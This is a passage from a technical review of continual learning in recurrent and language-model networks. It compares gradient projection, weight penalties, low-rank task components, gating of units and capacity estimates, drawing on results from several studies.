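The rule allows tasks to share subspaces. Tasks with the same response direction mostly shared their fixed-point structure while the stimulus was on, whereas Pro and Anti tasks used nearly perpendicular subspaces. A network also learned its second task faster if the first had the same response direction. To test whether the network relied on the shared subspaces, the researchers removed from its activity the dimensions that held 95% of another task's variance. This did more damage when the two tasks had the same response direction.

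The slight advantage of simultaneous training suggests that the left-hand projection has a drawback. In networks that learned all the tasks together, Pro and Anti trials that required the same response reached similar states before the response began, so both could use the same output dynamics. Duncker and colleagues explain that their rule makes it hard for paths from different starting points to converge like this. In the two-unit example, the left-hand projection blocks the connection that convergence would require, which runs from unit 2, used by the new task, to unit 1, which already produces the old response.

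### Penalties on individual weights

Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence add a penalty to the new task's error:

λ Σ ωᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the previous task, ωᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation estimates importance after training, from how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. Synaptic intelligence estimates it during training, from how much changes in each weight reduced the error.

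Such penalties treat each weight separately, but a unit responds to the combined effect of its weights. Suppose 100 units, each with activity 0.5, drive another unit through equally important weights. Changing one weight by 0.1 changes the unit's input by 0.05. Changing all 100 by 0.01 in the same direction incurs the same penalty but changes the input by 0.5, ten times as much. A projection avoids this problem because it blocks weight changes along the old activity pattern.

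The penalties can still work in recurrent networks. In *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020) trained networks on five tasks, each of which required repeating a short pattern in a different order. Average accuracy after the last task was 98.7% with elastic weight consolidation, 94.0% with synaptic intelligence and 71.1% without protection. Their networks had a separate readout for each task, whereas the Pro and Anti tasks require opposite responses through the same outputs. This may partly explain why their results differ from those of Duncker and colleagues.

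The penalties did much worse when the tasks required more memory. In another experiment, networks read handwritten digits as sequences of pen movements and sorted them into two classes. With one digit per sequence, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence both kept accuracy above 97% across five tasks. With four digits, their accuracy fell to 73% and 70%, respectively (chance is 50%), while a method that uses a second network to generate separate weights for each task reached 94%. Making sequences longer without adding anything to remember had little effect. Ehret and colleagues concluded that a heavy memory load makes many weights important at once, which leaves few weights free to learn new tasks.

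### Imperfect protection over long training

Because α is greater than zero, the projections slow harmful changes but don't stop them. If λ = 99α for some direction, P_in reduces any change that reads from it to 1% of its original size. If P_out also reduces changes that write to old directions to 1%, a change that both reads from and writes to old directions shrinks to 0.01%. Noise moves the activity a little in every direction, so α determines how much activity along a direction counts as use.

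Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, point out that learning with projected gradients stops only at a minimum of the new task's error, even if reaching it harms the old tasks. If projection slows a harmful change to 1% of its full speed, the change takes about 10,000 steps instead of 100, but it still happens. They show that the rule of Duncker and colleagues approximates a trust-region method, which limits each step by its likely effect on old tasks. Their own method also pulls the weights back towards their values after the previous task. It outperformed both weight penalties and projections in feedforward and recurrent networks.

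When protection is incomplete, the stored directions can go out of date. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) measured this in feedforward networks by recomputing, after each new task, the subspace in which the first task was vulnerable to forgetting. After four further tasks on handwritten digits, the subspace had rotated by 26 degrees on average, and some directions by as much as 83 degrees. On small photographs, the average rotation was 34 degrees. Recomputing the subspace requires inputs from the first task, which a learner may no longer have.

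### The link to operative dimensions

The left-hand projection protects almost the same directions as the operative column dimensions. Splitting MZ into its two sources gives

MZ = WR + BU

where the columns of R are the old activities and those of U are the old external inputs. The operative column dimensions are the left singular vectors of WR. Apart from the external input, P_out therefore protects the operative column subspace, computed from every state in the old tasks instead of 120 sampling locations. The two methods differ in how they use the directions. Krause and colleagues keep the first k and drop the rest, while Duncker and colleagues protect each direction according to how strongly the old tasks used it.

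The right-hand projection protects the activity itself rather than the operative row dimensions, so it has no such counterpart. Protecting the activity is the better choice. In the two-unit network with W = diag(2, 1) and activity (0, 1), protecting only the first operative row dimension would leave a third of the activity's squared length exposed to changes.

Krause and colleagues suggested protecting operative subspaces, citing Duncker and colleagues, but did not train any network this way. A search of preprints from 2023 onwards found no later test. A test would also have to protect the reading side, since the two-unit example shows that protecting column dimensions alone lets old activity drive new connections. It would be interesting to compare protecting all the directions that old tasks used with protecting only as many as a reduced network needs. If the smaller set preserved the old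 tasks equally well, more of the matrix would be available for new ones.

Hawes and Nolan's results give a reason to expect some loss. Their navigation agents needed many more dimensions at new speeds than at the training speeds. If a researcher protected only the dimensions that matter at the training speeds, later learning could overwrite the ones that correct errors at other speeds. The damage would appear only when someone tested the old task at those speeds.

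### How many tasks fit

The number of operative dimensions per task gives a rough estimate of how many tasks a network can hold. If every task needs its own set of column dimensions, perpendicular to those of the other tasks, a network of 100 units has room for six tasks like integration, at 15 dimensions each, or three like sine-wave generation, at 29 each.

Ehret and colleagues derived the same kind of limit for linear recurrent networks. They assumed that the tasks have nothing in common, so any overlap in their processing causes interference. Each task k then needs its own subspace, of dimension p_k, and the recurrent weights must keep its activity inside that subspace from one step to the next. If the coordinates follow these subspaces, the weight matrix has one block for each task and zeros between the blocks. The blocks fit only if

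p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K ≤ N

The limit applies to any method that uses one set of recurrent weights for all tasks, including simultaneous training. It also fits their finding that tasks with a heavier memory load are harder to combine, because remembering more takes up more dimensions.

More tasks fit when they share dimensions. If each task needs 15 dimensions and s of these are common to all tasks, K tasks need s + K(15 − s) dimensions in total. Nine tasks then fit into 100 dimensions with s = 5, and 18 fit with s = 10. If each task needs 29 dimensions, sharing 20 of them raises the number of tasks that fit from three to eight.

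A nonlinear network may do even better, because it can use the same directions for different functions, as Valente and colleagues' rank-one networks did. But the counts of 15 and 29 assume that a reduced network may have up to four times the original error, so protecting an old task more strictly would take more dimensions. In the integration task, the external inputs add as many as four more dimensions. Duncker and colleagues' experiment cannot settle the question, because it had only four tasks, which shared much of their structure.

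Sharing also works only if the new task can use the protected dynamics as they are. The gradient G is a sum of error signals, each multiplied by some zᵀ from the new task, so it can only change how the network responds to directions that the new task visits. If all of these directions lie in the protected subspace, P_in removes the entire gradient and the network cannot learn. *TRGP* (2022) identifies this problem in feedforward networks whose new inputs overlap strongly with old ones. In Duncker and colleagues' experiment, the network can still learn through the rule inputs. The input for a new task was silent during the earlier ones, so the right-hand projection leaves its weights free to change, and these changes can move the activity into unused directions.

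Protecting old dynamics exactly also prevents them from improving when the network later learns something relevant. The alternative is to give the network separate components and choose among them. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025) report in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* that gated low-rank components reduced forgetting more than either elastic weight consolidation or the projection rule.

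### Protecting the largest singular directions

The projections of Duncker and colleagues require a record of the activity in every old task. Nobody can easily make such a record for a pretrained language model, because its training text is usually unavailable and covers far more than a handful of tasks. In October 2026, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, proposed choosing the protected directions from the weights alone. Their method, Subspace Tuning, replaces each change ΔW with

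(I − U_kU_kᵀ) ΔW (I − V_kV_kᵀ)

where U_k and V_k contain the writing and reading directions of the k largest singular components of W. This has the same two-sided form as the earlier rule, but it selects directions by size instead of use.

They usually protected 99% of the components. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this leaves 41 reading and 41 writing directions free, so training can adjust 1,681 independent numbers out of 16.8 million. Rectangular matrices leave more free because they have extra directions on their longer side.

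The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, after training in four separate domains: science, finance, pathology and medicine. Prior capability is the average score on five general tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. OPLoRA is a rival method that protects only the 16 to 128 largest directions.

| Training | Accuracy in the new domain (%) | Prior capability (%) |
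|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| OPLoRA | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| Subspace Tuning | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Subspace Tuning, with directions recomputed every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

With Subspace Tuning, the model learned the new domains as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning and lost almost none of its earlier abilities. Recomputing the protected directions during training improved learning but caused some forgetting. The method also worked well when the model learned three domains in a row.

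Chavan and colleagues also found a practical problem that affects any rule of this type. Most researchers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. If Adam halves the second entry, the step becomes (1, −0.5), which is no longer perpendicular. In a small test, projecting only the gradient left 69% of the final weight change in protected directions, while projecting Adam's step left none. Duncker and colleagues formulated their rule for plain gradient descent, where projecting the gradient is equivalent to projecting the step, so anyone who combines it with Adam should project the final step.

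Despite the good results, size may not be the right guide to which components to protect. In the two-unit network whose weights have rows (3, 3) and (1, −1), the smaller component can supply the whole recurrent input, so training could delete a component the network needs if a method protects only the larger one. Subspace Tuning may likewise leave some directions that the model uses unprotected, since Staats and colleagues found small components aligned with the main directions of activity in some language-model matrices.

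The number of protected directions may matter more than their size. When Chavan and colleagues protected 10%, 50% and 90% of the components during training on financial questions, prior capability rose with each increase. If the old abilities depended only on the largest components, protecting 10% should have been enough. Raising OPLoRA's protection to 99% also increased its average prior capability, from 63.1% to 73.1%. However, protecting more directions also leaves training fewer ways to change the model, so these comparisons do not show whether the gains came from protecting particular directions or from restricting change overall. One could separate these effects by comparing three versions of the method that leave the same number of directions free, choosing either the smallest, a random set, or those least active on a broad sample of text.

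Size would be a poor criterion for choosing which components to protect in a small recurrent network. Protecting 99 of 100 components would leave one reading and one writing direction, and so only one number to adjust. Protecting fewer could leave important components exposed, because the largest components of the networks that Krause and colleagues studied had little to do with their function. Language models have enough spare directions for this crude criterion to work, at least for the few domains that researchers have added so far. But their matrices will also fill up eventually if each new skill needs its own directions, and Chavan and colleagues name longer sequences of tasks as an important next test.

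## Giving each function its own low-rank component

Gradient projection uses unused directions in a matrix that all tasks share. Another way to prevent interference is to give each function its own part of the network in advance, which can be a low-rank component of W or a group of units. Some mechanism then has to determine which part runs at each moment.

### A component for each phase of a task

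In October 2025, Shan and colleagues gave a component to each phase of a task instead of each whole task, because different tasks often share phases. They used the four tasks of Duncker and colleagues and two others, DMPro and DMAnti, in which the network compares the strengths of two stimuli.

| Task | Phases |
|---|---|
| DelayPro | fixation, stimulus, response towards the visible stimulus |
| DelayAnti | fixation, stimulus, response away from the visible stimulus |
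| MemoryPro | fixation, stimulus, memory, response towards the remembered stimulus |
| MemoryAnti | fixation, stimulus, memory, response away from the remembered stimulus |
| DMPro | fixation, two stimuli, response towards the stronger |
| DMAnti | fixation, two stimuli, response towards the weaker |

One system, the task model, infers the current phase. The other, a recurrent network of 256 units, produces the response. If the task model gives phase z a probability of p_t(z) at time t, the network's recurrent weights at that moment are

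W_t = Σ p_t(z) U_z V_zᵀ

where the sum runs over all phases. U_z and V_z have three columns each, so every phase has a component of rank three. The input weights, output weights and biases follow the same formula.

When the task model assigns all probability to one phase, only that phase's component is active. The gradient for a component also contains the factor p_t(z), so training on one task does not change components that belong only to other tasks. Two components can use the same directions because they are not active at the same time.

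The task model learns from one trial at a time. It stores the average inputs and target outputs of each phase under each of eight stimulus conditions, and the probabilities of moving from one phase to another in each task. In each new trial, a clustering algorithm finds the stretches in which inputs and targets are roughly constant. If a stretch matches a stored phase, the network reuses that phase's component. If not, the task model assigns the stretch an empty slot from a large reserve, and the network trains a new component. For example, a network that has learned DelayPro needs only one new component for DelayAnti, for its response.

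The task model cannot distinguish phases that have the same inputs and targets. Fixation and memory both present no stimulus and require no response, so the model merged them and learned nine phases instead of ten. All six tasks use the merged component, and it continues to change. To limit the damage to earlier tasks, Shan and colleagues halve a component's learning rate after each task that uses it. By the sixth task, the merged component learns at 1/32 of its original rate.

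### Forgetting, transfer and new combinations

The network learned the six tasks in sequence, with 256,000 trials for each and no return to earlier ones. Afterward it performed well on all six, and this result held in four different task orders. A network trained with elastic weight consolidation forgot earlier tasks. Gradient projection reduced this forgetting, but each new task became harder to learn. The comparison networks had 69,379 trainable parameters, about twice the 34,587 in the network with separate components.

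Low-rank components alone do not explain the result. Shan and colleagues also tested a network whose recurrent weights had rank 27, the same as the nine components together. A second network scaled the components of these weights up or down. When both networks were trained together by gradient descent, they quickly forgot earlier tasks, probably because each new task could change both the components and the way the second network combined them.

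Sharing components also sped up learning. For nearly every pair of tasks, the error on the second task fell faster than when the network learned it from scratch. The main exceptions were the memory tasks, which sometimes ended with a slightly higher error if the network had first learned a task of another type.

Learning a later task could also improve performance on an earlier one. When training on the first task stopped after 2,560 trials, before the network was proficient, error on that task kept falling while the network learned a second task with some of the same phases. Gradient projection did not produce this improvement.

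In the last experiment, the networks first learned MemoryPro and versions of both memory tasks without the memory phase. They then had to learn the full MemoryAnti task, which contained only familiar phases in a new order. Shan and colleagues froze their recurrent network and trained only the task model, while the other methods trained the whole network.

| Method | Trials on the new task | Accuracy (%) |
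|---|---|---|
| Separate components | 40 | about 83 |
| Second network that generates the weights | 512 | 64 |
| Ordinary training | 512 | 56 |
| Gradient projection | 512 | 53 |

The new task required no new computation, so the experiment tests whether a network can recombine computations it has already learned. But the components are not fully independent, because the response component has to read the stimulus direction from the state left by the memory component, and the Anti response never followed a memory phase in training. This may partly explain why accuracy was not higher.

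### Components that share units can interfere

In the network of Shan and colleagues, inactive components cannot interfere because their weights are zero. Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, analysed what happens when all the components stay switched on. The journal eLife published the preprint with its reviews in September 2026. The weight matrix is

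W = Σ D_μ (m_μ1 n_μ1ᵀ + … + m_μR n_μRᵀ)

where the sum runs over P tasks. Each task μ has a component of rank R and strength D_μ. The vectors are random, so in a large network those of different tasks are almost perpendicular. Within a task, the overlaps between the vectors n and m form a small matrix A_μ, which has the same role as the single overlap c in a rank-one network. A "task" here is a self-contained pattern of dynamics, such as an oscillation or a choice between two stable states, without inputs or outputs.

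Two such components can interfere even if their vectors are exactly perpendicular, because they share the same units. Strong activity in one component pushes the units towards the flat ends of their response curve, where they respond less to all further input. Let g be the average slope of this curve and S_μ the largest real part of the eigenvalues of A_μ. Activity in component μ grows if

g D_μ S_μ > 1

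and fades if the product is below 1.

Marschall and colleagues combined an oscillation of strength 2.2 with a pair of stable states of strength 2, both with S = 0.8. Near rest, g is 1 and the products of strength, S and g are 1.76 and 1.6, so activity grows in both components. The oscillation stops growing when its product has fallen to about 1, at g ≈ 0.57. The other component's product is then about 0.91, so its activity dies out and the network loses its two stable states. When the researchers swapped the strengths, the oscillation died out instead.

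In this model, only one task can remain active in the long run because all units share one average slope. A network with several distinct populations has a separate average slope for each, which might allow several tasks to run at once.

### When many components produce chaos

With many tasks, the small overlaps between vectors also matter. Two random vectors of length one in a network of N units typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is negligible for two tasks, but the effects add up when the number of tasks is proportional to N. As Marschall and colleagues added tasks to a simulated network, its dominant oscillation weakened gradually and then collapsed. The activity became irregular, with no task dominating. They describe this activity as chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting states grow.

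This state requires two conditions. First, the weights must be strong enough overall to sustain activity. Their strength is

G² = (P/N) × R × (average of D_μ²)

In a network of independent random weights, activity sustains itself when G exceeds 1, but here the threshold also depends on the overlaps within each task. The product g D_μ S_μ must also stay below 1 for every task, so that no single task dominates.

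One eLife reviewer considers this the familiar transition to chaos in random networks. The reviewer argues that adding tasks triggers it only because each new task keeps its full strength, which raises G. If the strengths fell enough to keep G constant, the number of tasks would not matter. The reviewer also objects that irregular activity does not prove chaos, and says the paper should measure whether nearby states move apart.

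### Selecting a task with a small change

Increasing D_μ until g D_μ S_μ exceeds 1 selects task μ. The task's activity then grows until it controls the slope g and suppresses the other tasks. Just above the threshold, individual units still fluctuate irregularly, but the task's own dynamics are smooth because the fluctuations average out across units. Increasing D_μ further removes the fluctuations. This threshold is exact for a large network made of random oscillations, but in general one has to solve the equations numerically.

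If all P components have the same strength, increasing one by a fraction f changes the weight matrix W by about f/√P of its total size. With 500 tasks, making one component 50% stronger changes W by only about 2%.

The strength a task needs depends on the other tasks and on its own dynamics. More tasks cause stronger fluctuations, which lower g and raise the threshold. In the formulas of Marschall and colleagues, the threshold for an oscillation that advances by ω radians per time constant is proportional to √(1 + ω²). An oscillation with ω = 1 therefore needs 41% more strength than a very slow one.

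The theory also explains how a full-rank matrix can produce low-dimensional activity. If each task has a rank-two component and there are half as many tasks as units, W can have full rank. But when one task fully dominates, the dimension of the activity depends only on that task, even though the rank of W depends on all the tasks the network can do.

It is less clear how a brain would strengthen one component. Another eLife reviewer notes that changing the gain of individual neurons would not be enough, because it rescales whole rows or columns of W that all tasks share. Marschall and colleagues suggest that each component could pass through its own relay neurons, perhaps in the thalamus. The vectors n would then be the weights onto the relay neurons, and the vectors m would be the weights from them back to the network, so changing the gain of one component's R relay neurons would scale only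 that component.

In simulations, a constant input along a task's writing directions did not select that task. The same reviewer points out that trained networks do switch tasks in response to inputs, and that Marschall and colleagues had not tried inputs along the reading directions. An input can also change the slopes of particular units, as the context cues did in Valente and colleagues' networks.

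### Separate units for each task

Tasks that use separate units cannot interfere through a shared slope. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe, September 2026) proposed a method that assigns units to tasks and recycles the ones a task does not need. The networks learn from recordings of a dynamical system and must then reproduce its behaviour over thousands of steps without further input, which is a demanding test of forgetting.

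Each free unit i has a gate h_i between 0 and 1, and the connection from unit j to unit i becomes h_i h_j W_ij. At the start of a task, all gates are almost fully open. A penalty on open gates then closes those that contribute little. After training, the researchers freeze the units whose gates are above 0.5 and reset the rest for the next task. New units can read from frozen ones, but connections in the other direction stay at zero. For three tasks, the matrix is

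W = [W₁₁, 0, 0; W₂₁, W₂₂, 0; W₃₁, W₃₂, W₃₃]

where semicolons separate the rows of blocks. Later learning cannot affect earlier dynamics, so the network forgets nothing. All the systems it has learned also run at the same time, each with its own output units.

In the main benchmark, a network of 160 units was trained on four systems in sequence, one periodic and three chaotic. The score measures how much the regions visited by the network's path differ from those visited by the real system, with 0 as a perfect match. The table gives the median score over ten runs for the worst of the four systems after all training. The replay methods mix earlier recordings, or data the network generated itself, into later training. CLNP is an older method that also assigns units to tasks, but selects them by their average activity after training.

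| Method | Score of the worst system | Units used |
|---|---|---|
| Recyclable gating | 1.26 | 63 |
| Training on all four systems together | 3.37 | 160 |
| CLNP | 3.81 | 123.5 |
| Replay of generated data | 7.39 | 160 |
| Replay of earlier recordings | 10.11 | 160 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | diverged | 160 |

CLNP ran out of free units in three of the ten runs. On a second set of four chaotic systems, recyclable gating scored 0.77 and replay of generated data scored 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hashemi and colleagues did not compare their method with gradient projection.

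Connections from old units to new ones helped only when the tasks were related. They allowed better reconstructions with fewer units when the four tasks were the same chaotic system with different settings, but brought no clear benefit in the main benchmark.

### How quickly a fixed network fills up

The number of units each task keeps gives a rough estimate of how many tasks a network can hold. The last column assumes that later tasks would need, on average, as many units as the first ones.

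| Tasks learned with recyclable gating | Network size | Share used | Units per task | Tasks until full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 systems, main benchmark | 160 | 39% | 16 | 10 |
| 4 systems, second benchmark | 160 | 61% | 25 | 6 |
| Walking patterns of 12 people | 1,024 | 48% | 41 | 25 |
| 9 cognitive tasks | 120 | 30% | 4 | 30 |

On the cognitive tasks, recyclable gating had the highest final accuracy of the methods tested, while CLNP used about 80% of the network. These tasks needed about four units each, far fewer than the 15 operative dimensions of a typical integration network. The two counts are compatible because the gates favor compact solutions during training, whereas Krause and colleagues reduced networks trained without that pressure.

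The estimates also depend on how accurate the network has to be. In the main benchmark, a weaker penalty on open gates improved the score from 1.26 to 0.92 but used 116 units, leaving room for only about five systems in total. Recycling delays the network filling up but cannot prevent it, because the method never releases a frozen unit.

The design of Shan and colleagues has no such limit on units, since every component can use all of them. But each new phase adds 3,843 parameters, so a network with 18 phases would have about as many as their unrestricted network.

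### What each design has to know

| Design | Information about the current task | Capacity | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Task label; the task model infers the phase | Grows with each added component | Shared components, which can still improve |
| Marschall and colleagues | Which component to strengthen | Many tasks, but one active at a time | None, because the tasks are independent |
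| Hashemi and colleagues | Task label and boundaries in training; which outputs to read afterwards | Fixed number of units | New units read from frozen ones |

None of the three designs can identify the current task on its own. Shan and colleagues' design comes closest, but its task model still needs the task label when the network is in use. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti have the same inputs at the end of the memory phase, so only the label determines which response component to activate. During training, the task model also receives the correct outputs, which make the phases easier to identify.

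The designs that reuse earlier learning make different compromises. Shan and colleagues let shared components change, so an earlier task can improve but could also get worse, whereas Hashemi and colleagues' design prevents both the improvement and the decline.

### What this implies for ordinary networks

These designs show that a network can perform many tasks with separate parts, but not that ordinary training produces the same parts. The researchers chose the division, and other divisions are possible. For example, Shan and colleagues gave Pro and Anti responses separate components, but they acknowledge that one component could produce movement in a given direction whatever the rule. They say the ordinary multitask networks of Driscoll and colleagues seem to have found this second solution.

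The theory of Marschall and colleagues also makes ablations in ordinary networks harder to interpret. In their two-task example, deleting the oscillation's component would raise the slope g and bring back the two stable states. An ablation can therefore change behaviour by releasing a suppressed function as well as by removing an active one. This can happen even when the subspaces are perpendicular, because the components still share units.

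Researchers could also test a component by strengthening it instead of deleting it. In a network trained on context-dependent integration, they could slightly increase the part of W that writes to one context's operative dimensions while the cue still indicates the other context. If the network began to integrate the wrong input, this would show that the part can select which function the network performs, which deleting it could not show.
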